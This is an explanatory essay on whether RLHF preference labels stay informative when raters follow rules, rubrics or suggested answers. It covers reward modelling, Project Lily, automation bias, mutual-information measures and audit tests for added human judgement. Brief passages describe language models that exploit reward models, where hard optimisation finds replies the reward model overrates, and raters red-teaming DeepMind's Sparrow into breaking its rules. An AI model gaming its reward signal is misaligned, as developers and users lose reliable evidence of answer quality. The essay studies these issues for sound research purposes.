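# Whether human preference labels stay informative when raters follow fixed procedures

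## How preference labels are collected and what they are used for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its output. A company pays raters (many papers call them annotators or labellers) to read the model's replies and record which ones are better. Raters usually choose between two replies, but sometimes they give a score instead. Each recorded judgment is called a preference label.

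OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, both published work on the method in 2022, and both still use human reviewers. Mercor, a firm that supplies such workers to AI companies, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that developers can also take preference labels from other AI models or from programs that check answers automatically. People remain useful for judging answers that no program can check.

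### From a comparison to a trained model

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train software agents on tasks for which a scoring formula was hard to write. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip. The clips lasted a second or two, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to choose. They could also call a tie or decline to compare.

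Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a wide range of written requests. Starting from OpenAI's language model GPT-3, they first trained it on example answers that contractors had written. Then came the three steps that people usually mean by RLHF:

1. Raters compare outputs. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, so one ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse reply.
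2. A reward model learns to predict the raters' choices. This is a second neural network, which takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out one number, the reward.
3. The language model trains towards high reward. It writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point, because hard enough training turns up replies that the reward model overrates.

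Companies adopted this method because raters preferred the replies of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. No human reads the model's replies in the third step, so the raters' opinions affect the language model only through the reward model, which learns them only from the labels.

The usual link between labels and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians published in 1952 for contests between two items. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of replies A and B, then

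$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, so by the formula a rater should pick A about 73 times out of 100. With a gap of 3 the figure is about 95, and with no gap it is 50. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

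Training uses the formula to infer rewards from choices. For each pair, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. The training program adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over many thousands of pairs.

Anyone who uses the formula assumes that each reply has a hidden quality score that is the same for all raters. Raters' choices are assumed to follow that score with some noise, which matters less as the gap between two replies widens. Real people break these assumptions, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists some of the ways. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and yet C to A, because a different feature decides each comparison. Raters also differ from one another, and pairwise choices alone do not reveal what kinds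 of rater produced them. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted for one problem. Because people make mistakes even on obvious cases, they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that labels reflect fatigue, task instructions and the rater's expertise as well as quality.

Training can run on any set of choices. For example, the Bradley–Terry model would fit the choices of a rater who always picked the shorter reply very well, and the hidden "quality" it inferred would be shortness.

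A reward model can predict raters' choices accurately and still be wrong about which reply is better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that when Anthropic's reward models were trained on helpfulness labels alone, their predicted probabilities matched raters' choices very closely. They also tested the models on comparisons written by people, with an agreed better answer. In one pair, about how American presidential elections work, the better reply admitted ignorance and suggested a web search, while the worse one gave a fluent explanation containing mistakes. The reward models scored the worse reply much higher. This was a hard case, because researchers had written the worse reply by hand and it probably looked unlike anything in the training data. But the raters had not been checking facts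 either. Although Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful", they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

### A rater's task at Project Lily

By 2026, a rater's job could be much more structured than picking a video clip. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and grade the replies. The account draws on leaked instruction guides, internal chat channels and prompts.

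A rater on Project Lily chooses a task from a dashboard and sees a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, but without the username. A summary above the prompt may describe what the user has used the chatbot for in the past and, occasionally, where they live. After reading this, the rater summarizes what the user seems to be asking for, then scores and critiques several replies generated by ChatGPT. The scale runs from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Under the project's guide, raters must escalate prompts that raise a safety concern or contain personal information.

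These are scores, but a developer can convert them into choices between two replies by treating a reply that gets a six as preferred to one that gets a four. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts scores and critiques as preference data alongside comparisons.

Raters use written guidance to decide which responses deserve a seven. One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in style. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* recounts that more specific rules tell raters to look out for flattery, patronising tones, too many emojis and what the project calls "AI-speak". ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but it may not claim experience it has never had, such as by writing "as a chef, I like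 to...".

The definition includes accuracy, but Tom's Hardware also reports that the project only flags obvious factual mistakes, and guesses that other teams check accuracy more fully. If so, a seven from Project Lily mostly reflects whether the reply addressed what the user asked in the right tone. That is useful to a developer, but it isn't evidence that anyone checked the facts.

One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. This is one anonymous contractor, paid more than $50 an hour, and many people would describe their jobs similarly. But changing guidelines can also make the labels harder to interpret. Suppose raters are told to reward a friendly opening line in March and penalise it in April. Two careful raters could then give the same reply a six and a four without disagreeing about its quality. Unless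 someone records which version of the guide each rater used, reward model training can only treat the difference as noise or as a fact about the replies.

### Rules, steps and suggested answers

A fixed procedure is anything that sets in advance how a rater reaches a verdict. Without one, the rater gives an overall judgement, a verdict on the output as a whole with no prescribed criteria or weights. Bai and colleagues came close to using overall judgements. They asked raters for the more helpful and honest reply, and mostly left them to decide what "helpful" meant. Project Lily is much further from using overall judgements.

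Written rules are the most familiar fixed procedure. They range from loose, such as an instruction to prefer honest replies, to strict, such as a ban on a phrase. A rubric is stricter still. It lists criteria with points, and the rater scores each one and adds up the scores. For example, a rubric might give three points for answering the question, two for clear writing and one for tone. The rater still has to judge each criterion, but the total decides which reply wins, so the winner may be one the rater would not have chosen after simply reading the replies.

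A rule given to raters may affect how the trained model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning that a reply should admit what it does not know. The trained model then hedged on questions that hardly called for it. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and went on to discuss the weight of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that raters had over-rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned this. They did not test this by changing the rule, so it remains a plausible guess.

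A workflow fixes what the rater does and when, without necessarily saying what counts as good. In Project Lily's workflow, for example, raters read, summarise and then rate. Writing the summary makes them think about what the user wanted before a fluent reply can distract them, which seems sensible, but one misreading can spoil every score that follows. A workflow can also include time limits. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor says that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that overran.

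In some procedures, a program suggests a score or a preferred reply before the rater has formed a judgment, and the rater confirms or changes it. Project Lily reportedly does not work this way, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* describes contractors who lost their places on OpenAI projects for getting AI help. Software does assist with labelling elsewhere, and *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* warns that people who label images with an algorithm's help may come to over-rely on it.

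Researchers have two names for that over-reliance. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Both terms come from research on supervisors, people who review or approve what an automated system does, such as pilots watching an autopilot or doctors using a diagnostic aid. The two overlap, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, offers a joint explanation. It found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

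*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition of automation bias, which divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, while in an error of commission, they follow a bad recommendation. A rater would make the first kind by passing over a false claim that the software had not marked, and the second by entering the software's suggested score of six for a reply that deserved a three.

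Strictly, both terms apply only when raters have an automated system to rely on. Someone who fills in a paper rubric without paying attention may produce an equally uninformative label, but this is not automation bias. Because the causes differ, a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

### A judgement or the result of a procedure

Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. A fixed procedure formalises part of the rater's verdict. If it formalises enough of the verdict, the company is paying a person to apply a rule that a program could have applied. Any given label may therefore record a judgement of the output or only the result of the procedure.

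A reply might open with "as a chef, I like to..." and then give an excellent recipe. If a rater reads it through, likes the recipe and takes off a point for the opening, the label reflects both. Another rater might spot the banned phrase, enter a three and move on, in which case the label mostly reflects the presence of the phrase. If the first rater also gives a three, nobody can tell the two labels apart.

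The second label still has some use. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to stop claiming to have worked in catering, and raters who consistently apply a rule against such claims help achieve that. A rule can also help raters notice something they would have missed. But the score is misleading when a developer treats it as a judgment of the whole reply.

In measurement theory, reliability is how consistent a measurement is across raters or repeats, and validity is whether it tracks what it is meant to measure. If raters all look for the same phrase in a recipe, their scores will be extremely reliable but may have almost no validity as a measure of how good the recipe is.

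Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the field has focused on processing labels and too rarely asked whether they contain preferences at all. The standard pipeline assumes that the rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters' labels recovers the true signal. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are rating, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions. They doubt the approximation in ambiguous and value-laden cases, where a rater may have no settled view but must still enter a label.

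A label alone does not show how the rater arrived at it, so a company has to find out by other means, often by planting test items in the ordinary work. A gold item has a correct answer fixed beforehand. A seeded error is a deliberate fault in an output or a suggestion, used to test whether the reviewer notices it. A repeat item comes back to the same rater later, identical or reworded, to test consistency. A rater who only looks for banned phrases would pass the repeat items, but a seeded error in a recipe, such as a tablespoon of salt where the dish needs a pinch, would be much more likely to expose the problem.

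## What makes a label informative

A label can be informative even when a fixed rule determines it. Suppose raters must prefer whichever reply cites a source, and replies with a citation are better 70% of the time. A rater compares two answers about a medicine, sees that only one has a citation, and picks it. The label carries some information about which answer is better, but none beyond the presence of the citation, which a short program could have detected.

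### Information about quality and added information

Mutual information, a measure from information theory, distinguishes these two things. The mutual information between a label and an output's quality is the average amount by which learning the label reduces uncertainty about the quality. It is zero when the two are statistically independent, meaning that no label changes the probability that the output has a given quality.

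Let L be the label, Q the quality of the output, and X the features that the fixed procedure depends on, such as a citation, the scores on a rubric or a suggested answer on the screen. A developer may want to know whether

$$I(L;Q) > 0$$

which means that the label carries some information about quality. A developer may also want to know whether

$$I(L;Q \mid X) > 0$$

which means that the label still carries information for someone who already knows X. Call this second quantity the label's added information.

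The unit is the bit. If either of two replies is equally likely to be the better one, a developer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A label that is always right removes all of it, and a coin toss removes none. For a label that is right with probability p, the amount removed is

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A label that is right 75% of the time removes about 0.19 bits of uncertainty about which reply is better, and one that is right 70% of the time removes about 0.12. Mutual information ignores direction, so a rater who always picked the worse reply would score a full bit, the same as a perfect rater. A developer who knew the labels were reversed could flip them, but reward model training assumes the chosen reply is the better one. Someone therefore has to check separately that the labels tend to favor the better reply.

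If a rater follows a rule exactly, L is a fixed function of X. Anyone who knows X can work out the label, so seeing it can't change their view of the quality, and the added information is zero. In the citation example, the label has 0.12 bits of information about quality but no added information. Careless slips that have nothing to do with quality make the label noisier and leave the added information at zero.

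A program could replace a rater who only applies a fixed rule, but the labels are still useful if the rule is right more often than raters using their own judgement. With a rubric, how much information a label adds also depends on which part of the rater's work is already known. The total adds nothing for someone who has the score on each criterion, but a person may have needed plenty of judgement to decide that a reply deserved two points for clarity.

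X should contain only what the procedure depends on. If X contained the full text of both replies, even a careful expert who always gave the same verdict on the same text would add no information, because the text would determine the verdict. Zero added information is a bad sign only when X is much narrower, like a checklist.

### Which quality the label should track

Q can mean at least three different things, and the same label can be excellent for one and useless for another.

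A label can be informative about whether a response complies with a rule. If the rule bans a phrase, a label that records whether the phrase appears contains all the information about compliance.

Q can also mean the rater's own preference, in which case the rater needs to have one. Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a spectrum from genuine preferences to "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no opinion. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those flips may have happened because the inconsistent raters hold different views, rather than because their answers were noise.

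Finally, Q can mean how well the output serves the user. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *RLHS* that this can be far from what users like at the time. They trained two shopping chatbots, one on ratings given at the end of the conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. An AI model provided the ratings during training, but 200 people then tried the chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about products whose features were hidden. They decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again.

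At the end of the conversation, the two chatbots scored almost the same, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After people learned what they had bought, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while the other stayed at 3.71. The regret rates were 64% for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 23% for the other. For the former, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's first rating and how well the purchase turned out. Those first ratings were good evidence of satisfaction at the time but provided very little evidence of whether the user had bought the right television.

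### How much the features leave out

A rater can add information only if the features miss something. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much features miss, using 2.8 million texts and 317 million recorded human choices, including upvotes for jokes, acceptances of academic papers and decisions to merge code. For each task, they trained one model on the results of automatic checks, a second on those results plus an AI judge's scores on written criteria, and a third on all of these plus the text itself.

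On a Reddit forum for short stories, the model with checks and criteria ranked a popular story above an unpopular one about 67% of the time, compared with 79% for the model that read the text. Part of that lead came from features unrelated to quality, and the text model's figure fell towards 73% as the researchers corrected for more of them. Adding criteria didn't close the gap, since going from 8 to 144 raised the criteria model's figure from 61% to 67%, where the researchers estimated it would level off.

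So even a very long rubric would miss part of what those readers liked. The gap depends on who is choosing, though, and Spangher and colleagues found none for editors' best-of lists of stories. They estimated that criteria could capture at least 85% of predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, though less in some individual tasks, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Because these preferences come from votes and editorial decisions rather than paid raters, the results show only that raters could add something a rubric misses, not that they do.

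Labels can also depend on features that nobody wrote into the procedure. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people who compared outputs of differing quality chose the better one more often than chance, and about 66% of that advantage was associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps an excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it. Better outputs may need more words, so the association isn't necessarily a bias. But a developer who left length out of X could attribute the raters' preference for better outputs to judgement when word count could have predicted much of it.

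### Five raters and a shared suggestion

Giving raters suggested answers is a fixed procedure whose effect is easy to calculate. Suppose five raters compare the same two replies, and each picks the better one 75% of the time. Assume their mistakes are independent, so one rater's mistake on a pair doesn't make the others more likely to get it wrong.

Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

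$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

The majority is right when three, four or five raters are right:

$$10(0.75)^3(0.25)^2 + 5(0.75)^4(0.25) + (0.75)^5 \approx 0.896$$

So pairs of raters agree only 62.5% of the time, but the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

Now put a suggested answer on everyone's screen, and let it be right 70% of the time. Each rater copies it half the time and otherwise judges as before. This follows a model of voters and an opinion leader from Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*. Each rater's accuracy barely moves:

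$$0.5(0.70) + 0.5(0.75) = 0.725$$

We can calculate the group's results by treating right and wrong suggestions separately. When the suggestion is right, each rater is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5(0.75) = 0.875. When it is wrong, all the copiers are wrong, so the probability falls to 0.5(0.75) = 0.375. Within each case the raters are independent again, so the earlier formulas apply. When the suggestion is right, pairs agree 78.1% of the time and the majority is right 98.4% of the time. When it is wrong, the figures are 53.1% and 27.5%. Weighting the two cases by 0.7 and 0.3 gives 70.6% agreement and a majority that is right 77.1% of the time.

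| How often raters copy | One rater is right | Two raters agree | Majority is right | Added information per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 62.5% | 89.6% | 0.160 bits |
| Half the time | 72.5% | 70.6% | 77.1% | 0.055 bits |
| Always | 70% | 100% | 70% | 0 bits |

The suggestion raises agreement, even after correcting for chance, so a manager who watched only agreement would think the labels had improved. Checked against known answers, individual raters' accuracy falls by just 2.5 percentage points, which is easy to miss in a small sample. The majority's accuracy falls by 12.5 points, because a bad suggestion pushes many raters into the same mistake and leaves too few independent raters to outvote them.

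Hiring more raters can make the majority label less accurate. If raters copy the suggestion half the time, a panel of seven is right 76.9% of the time, slightly less often than a panel of five, and accuracy falls towards 70% for very large panels. This happens because most raters are wrong when the suggestion is wrong, so a bigger panel is more likely to produce a wrong majority. In this example, if raters copy less than one time in three, more than half of them are right even when the suggestion is wrong, so large panels approach perfect accuracy.

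The last column uses the suggestion as X and assumes that each reply is equally likely to be better. It shows how much the uncertainty about a rater's label falls when someone who already knows the suggestion also learns which reply is better. For raters who copy half the time, that is 0.722 − 0.667 = 0.055 bits. For raters who never copy, it is 0.971 − 0.811 = 0.160 bits. Copying half the time therefore removes about two thirds of the information each rater adds to the suggestion, even though raters who copy are right almost as often as those who don't.

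All of this generously assumes that every pair of replies is equally hard, that the raters' own mistakes are independent of each other and of the suggestion's mistakes, and that each rater decides whether to copy the suggestion by something like a private coin toss. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on circumstances such as the evidence that people share. Raters share nearly all their evidence, since they read the same two replies. One fluent false sentence could fool four of the five even with no suggestion on the screen, so 89.6% is probably too optimistic for real raters.

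The copying rate is also invented, and finding the real one would take experiments with suggested labels. Raters might copy mainly when they are stuck, which would do less damage and could even help. More accurate suggestions would also change the result. Suggestions that were right 90% of the time would match the five independent raters by themselves, and a company that had them might not need the raters.

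### A test that swaps verdicts

The right answers are known in the example, but with real data we have to test whether a person's verdict adds information beyond X. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and tried it on emergency-room doctors.

The doctors had to decide whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the gut. Hospitals have a formula for this, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine facts about the patient, including pulse, blood pressure and liver disease. Doctors can learn things the formula leaves out, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. The researchers treated a decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would do badly. They checked whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

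The test works like this:

1. Find pairs of patients who are identical, or nearly so, on the nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the doctors' decisions, so that each patient gets the decision meant for the other.
3. Count how many decisions are now wrong across all the pairs.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and see how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

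If the doctors used only the nine facts, or if whatever else they used was irrelevant, swapping their decisions within a pair would reduce the errors as often as it increased them. If swapping reliably increases the errors, the doctors knew something useful that wasn't in the nine facts. In the notation above, this tests the null hypothesis that I(L;Q | X) = 0, where L is the doctor's decision and Q is the patient's outcome.

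Alur and colleagues had records of 3,617 patients from three hospitals. In one run they formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical recorded facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair made no difference in 956 of these, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who did badly and sent home the one who didn't, and in two they had done the reverse. None of 1,000 rounds of random swapping did as well as the real decisions, so the doctors' results were very unlikely to be luck.

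The doctors admitted 86% of patients when only about 42% turned out to need it, so 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been correct 79% of the time. The doctors did worse partly because they were cautious. They caught 99% of the patients who did badly, while the rule would have caught 73%, and sending home a patient who is bleeding internally is a much worse mistake than wasting a bed. Their lower accuracy also doesn't mean they had nothing to add, because a person can be less accurate than a formula and still know things that would make it more accurate.

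Finding the pairs is hard. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine facts and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. With more facts, almost every patient would be unique. They instead grouped patients whom no algorithm of a chosen kind could usefully tell apart. Using simple decision trees that ask at most three questions, they needed only seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still carried information that the trees did not capture. The conclusion is weaker, though, because a more complicated algorithm might have captured that information.

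### When the verdict can change the outcome

The test assumes that the person's prediction doesn't affect what happens. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to a case where the person's judgment should affect what happens. They studied advisers at Georgia State University who used an early-warning system to support students. After each meeting, the adviser recorded which of 20 kinds of help they had given. The researchers paired students with similar administrative records, such as school grades and family finances, and swapped the recorded help within each pair, where the original test swaps predictions.

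They also had to look for both positive and negative links between help and results. An adviser who spots trouble that isn't in the records may help a student who then does badly anyway, so good advice can be linked to bad grades. Five kinds of help were significantly linked to students' results. Planning a degree was linked to high grades, and recommending a schedule was linked to staying enrolled. Correcting a schedule, discussing problems with progress and telling a student to make an appointment were all linked to lower grades.

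The five made up 67% of all the help that advisers gave, and Schechtman and colleagues describe this as the share that was potentially "expertly targeted". This is a loose upper estimate because it counts every schedule recommendation, including any that an adviser gave without much thought. Some of the links may also exist because students who ask for help with next term's schedule were probably planning to come back anyway. The researchers prove that data on records, actions and results alone can never establish that an action was expertly targeted, although a significant result is necessary under a standard assumption.

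They therefore also read the advisers' notes and found that advisers used information the early-warning system didn't have, such as students' money problems and personal circumstances. In a case based on a real one, a student couldn't walk far because of a medical condition, so the adviser found classes in nearby rooms.

### Using the test on preference labels

Preference labels are more like the emergency room than the advising office, because a rater's verdict on a piece of code doesn't change whether the code works. Suppose raters compare pairs of programs using a rubric for readability, comments and apparent correctness. The company could keep the comparisons in which exactly one program passes a set of hidden tests. It would then match comparisons in which the first program leads or trails the second by the same amount on every criterion, and also match on length and any suggested answer.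 If swapping the raters' verdicts between matched comparisons made them favor the failing program more often, the raters would have noticed something about the code that the rubric missed.

The scores used for matching should come from someone other than the rater under test. A rater who likes one program overall may raise its readability score to fit that opinion, and X would then already contain some of the judgement the company is looking for.

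Above all, the test needs an outcome that doesn't come from the same procedure. Another rater's label is a poor substitute, because if both raters saw the same suggestion and the company forgot to include it in X, the mistakes they share would look like insight. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models. Developers often check a reward model against labels kept out of its training, but if those labels come from the same raters, the check won't reveal a bias that the raters share.

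Hidden tests avoid this problem, though their results can be disappointing. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave coding tasks to 243 programmers, most of whom had help from one of seven AI models. How often people accepted the AI's suggestions, or copied code from its chat, was related to how helpful they found it, but not reliably to how quickly they finished or how many tasks they completed. Those models are old, most of the participants were students, and accepting a suggestion takes less thought than comparing two replies. But without the hidden tests, the acceptance figures would have looked like good evidence that the AI was helping.

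Many tasks have nothing like a hidden test. For a shopping recommendation, the company could ask users later whether they kept what they bought, as Liang and colleagues did. For a letter of condolence, it would probably have to rely on experienced readers who hadn't seen the rubric or the suggestion, and their opinions are only partly independent of the raters'.

The company would also need a lot of data. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs of patients provided any information, and when the researchers used just 100 pairs, only six did, too few for a clear result. Raters who follow a rubric closely will usually give matched comparisons the same verdict, and swapping two identical verdicts changes nothing. A company that finds no added information should therefore count the pairs in which a swap could have mattered before it concludes that its raters have stopped judging.

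## Written rules and scoring rubrics

A written procedure can set the questions a rater must answer about a reply, such as whether the facts are right and whether the tone is friendly. It can also set how those answers are combined into a verdict, for example by adding up points. A company can do either without the other.

When doctors and midwives give a newborn baby an Apgar score, they judge each criterion separately and combine the judgements with a formula. They award 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, then add up the points. Someone still has to judge how blue the baby looks, but the formula weights all five criteria equally, so nobody has to decide how much blueness matters compared with a slow pulse. If a hospital kept the checklist but dropped the total, doctors would still judge each criterion separately, but they would combine the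 judgements mentally.

Studies of rules and rubrics seem to contradict one another, and much of the contradiction disappears once we know which part each study changed.

### Asking for a view or imposing one

Some rules only replace the rater's own standard with someone else's. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes "descriptive" instructions, which encourage raters to apply their own beliefs, from "prescriptive" instructions, which ask raters to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

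To show the difference, they randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

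| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The first group agreed 73.9% of the time, but its kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, because the labels leaned heavily towards one answer.

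The third group's results are the most relevant to a company that writes guidelines. These people were asked about "the criteria for hate speech" but given only a short definition. They agreed no better than people who gave their personal opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance tend to apply their own views. If so, a company that tells raters to prefer "the more helpful reply" and defines helpfulness in one sentence is probably collecting personal opinions, even if it thinks it has set a standard.

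Detailed guidelines also change what the label means. A "hateful" label from the first group is evidence of how one person feels about a post, while the same label from the second group is evidence of what the guidelines imply about it. The jump in agreement doesn't show that the second group was better at recognising hatred, since the experiment had no correct labels to compare against.

There are still good reasons to impose one reading. If raters disagree under detailed guidelines, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and a company can fix both problems, whereas raters who disagree about their personal feelings may not have made any mistake. Guidelines also give critics something definite to argue with. But they never cover everything. A whistleblower revealed in 2021 that Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines, and even guidelines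 that long leave gaps that people have to fill with their own judgement.

### Anthropic's open question and DeepMind's 23 rules

In 2022, Anthropic and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave raters different amounts of instruction. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" for themselves, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be worth about as much as a smaller dataset with more checking. They selected raters by the quality of their writing rather than the quality of their labels, because they expected people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model to judge well too.

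Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues called this poor. Yet their largest reward model, trained only on the raters' labels, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the raters did. A likely explanation is that training on many people's labels averages out some of their individual quirks, which is roughly what Anthropic had hoped for.

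DeepMind gave its raters much narrower questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes 23 rules written for Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions with the help of web search. One rule was "Do not offer financial advice." A rater saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then recorded whether it had. Some rules covered mistakes that raters might otherwise have let pass, such as claiming to have a physical body.

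DeepMind's method differed only partly from Anthropic's, because DeepMind also used overall judgements. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies, and DeepMind trained Sparrow on both kinds of label.

Glaese and colleagues compared narrow questions about specific rules with one general question about harm. They collected 1,078 conversations. In about half, participants tried to make the model break a specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it say anything harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then checked every conversation against each specific rule and against one general rule about harm. The researchers merged the specific answers into one, counting a conversation as harmful if the model broke any specific rule. On Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, agreement was 0.53 for the merged answer and 0.37 for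 the general question.

Participants given a specific rule were also better at getting the model to break it. Those looking for harm in general rarely seem to have thought of financial advice, even though it was on their list.

At least 19 of the 566 conversations aimed at the general rule turned up harms that no specific rule covered. That is only about 3%, and Glaese and colleagues did not intend their rules to be complete. Still, a company that collected only rule-by-rule labels would record all 19 as clean and miss problems that nobody had anticipated.

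Keeping the rules separate also made the labels easier to learn from. One model was trained to predict violations of each rule, and another to predict only whether a conversation had broken any rule. The first ranked a harmful conversation above a clean one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the second. Even with half the training data, the first model reached 81%, which was higher than the second model's result with all of the data.

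*Safe RLHF* (2023) compared separate judgments of helpfulness and safety with a single verdict covering both. Raters agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but 61.7% on the single verdict. A rater giving a single verdict must decide how much danger a useful answer is worth, and people will decide differently. When the judgments are separate, the developer makes that trade-off instead and can adjust it during training.

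Answering narrow questions still takes judgement. When a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, one of DeepMind's researchers thought the reply assumed that the user was a woman. A colleague reread it and pointed out that it didn't. A third then noticed that Sparrow had described itself as "clearly not a male", which didn't make clear that it has no gender. These researchers knew the rules well and had time to discuss a single conversation.

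### Facts and violations

Raters give different labels when asked whether something breaks a rule than when asked about the facts, even if the rule depends only on simple facts. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a pet policy for an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code had three forbidden features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

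For each code, the researchers collected 20 people's answers on each of 2,000 pictures or comments in each of two conditions. One group reported whether each feature was present, without hearing about any rule. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting a single "yes" as a violation. The other group read the rule and reported whether the item broke it.

Logically, the two methods should give the same result, but the first produced more violations for all four codes. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. It was widest where the facts were debatable. The two methods gave significantly different labels to 63% of the meals that people disagreed about. Telling the first group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the gap.

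The formula could explain some of this gap. If people mistakenly report each of three features 10% of the time, independently, then 27% of items with none of the features will count as violations. But the gap was already present in the answers about single features. For 11 of the 12 features, people were less likely to report the feature when they were judging a violation. They apparently applied a stricter standard, such as requiring a dog to be larger before calling it "large" when it could lose its home as a result.

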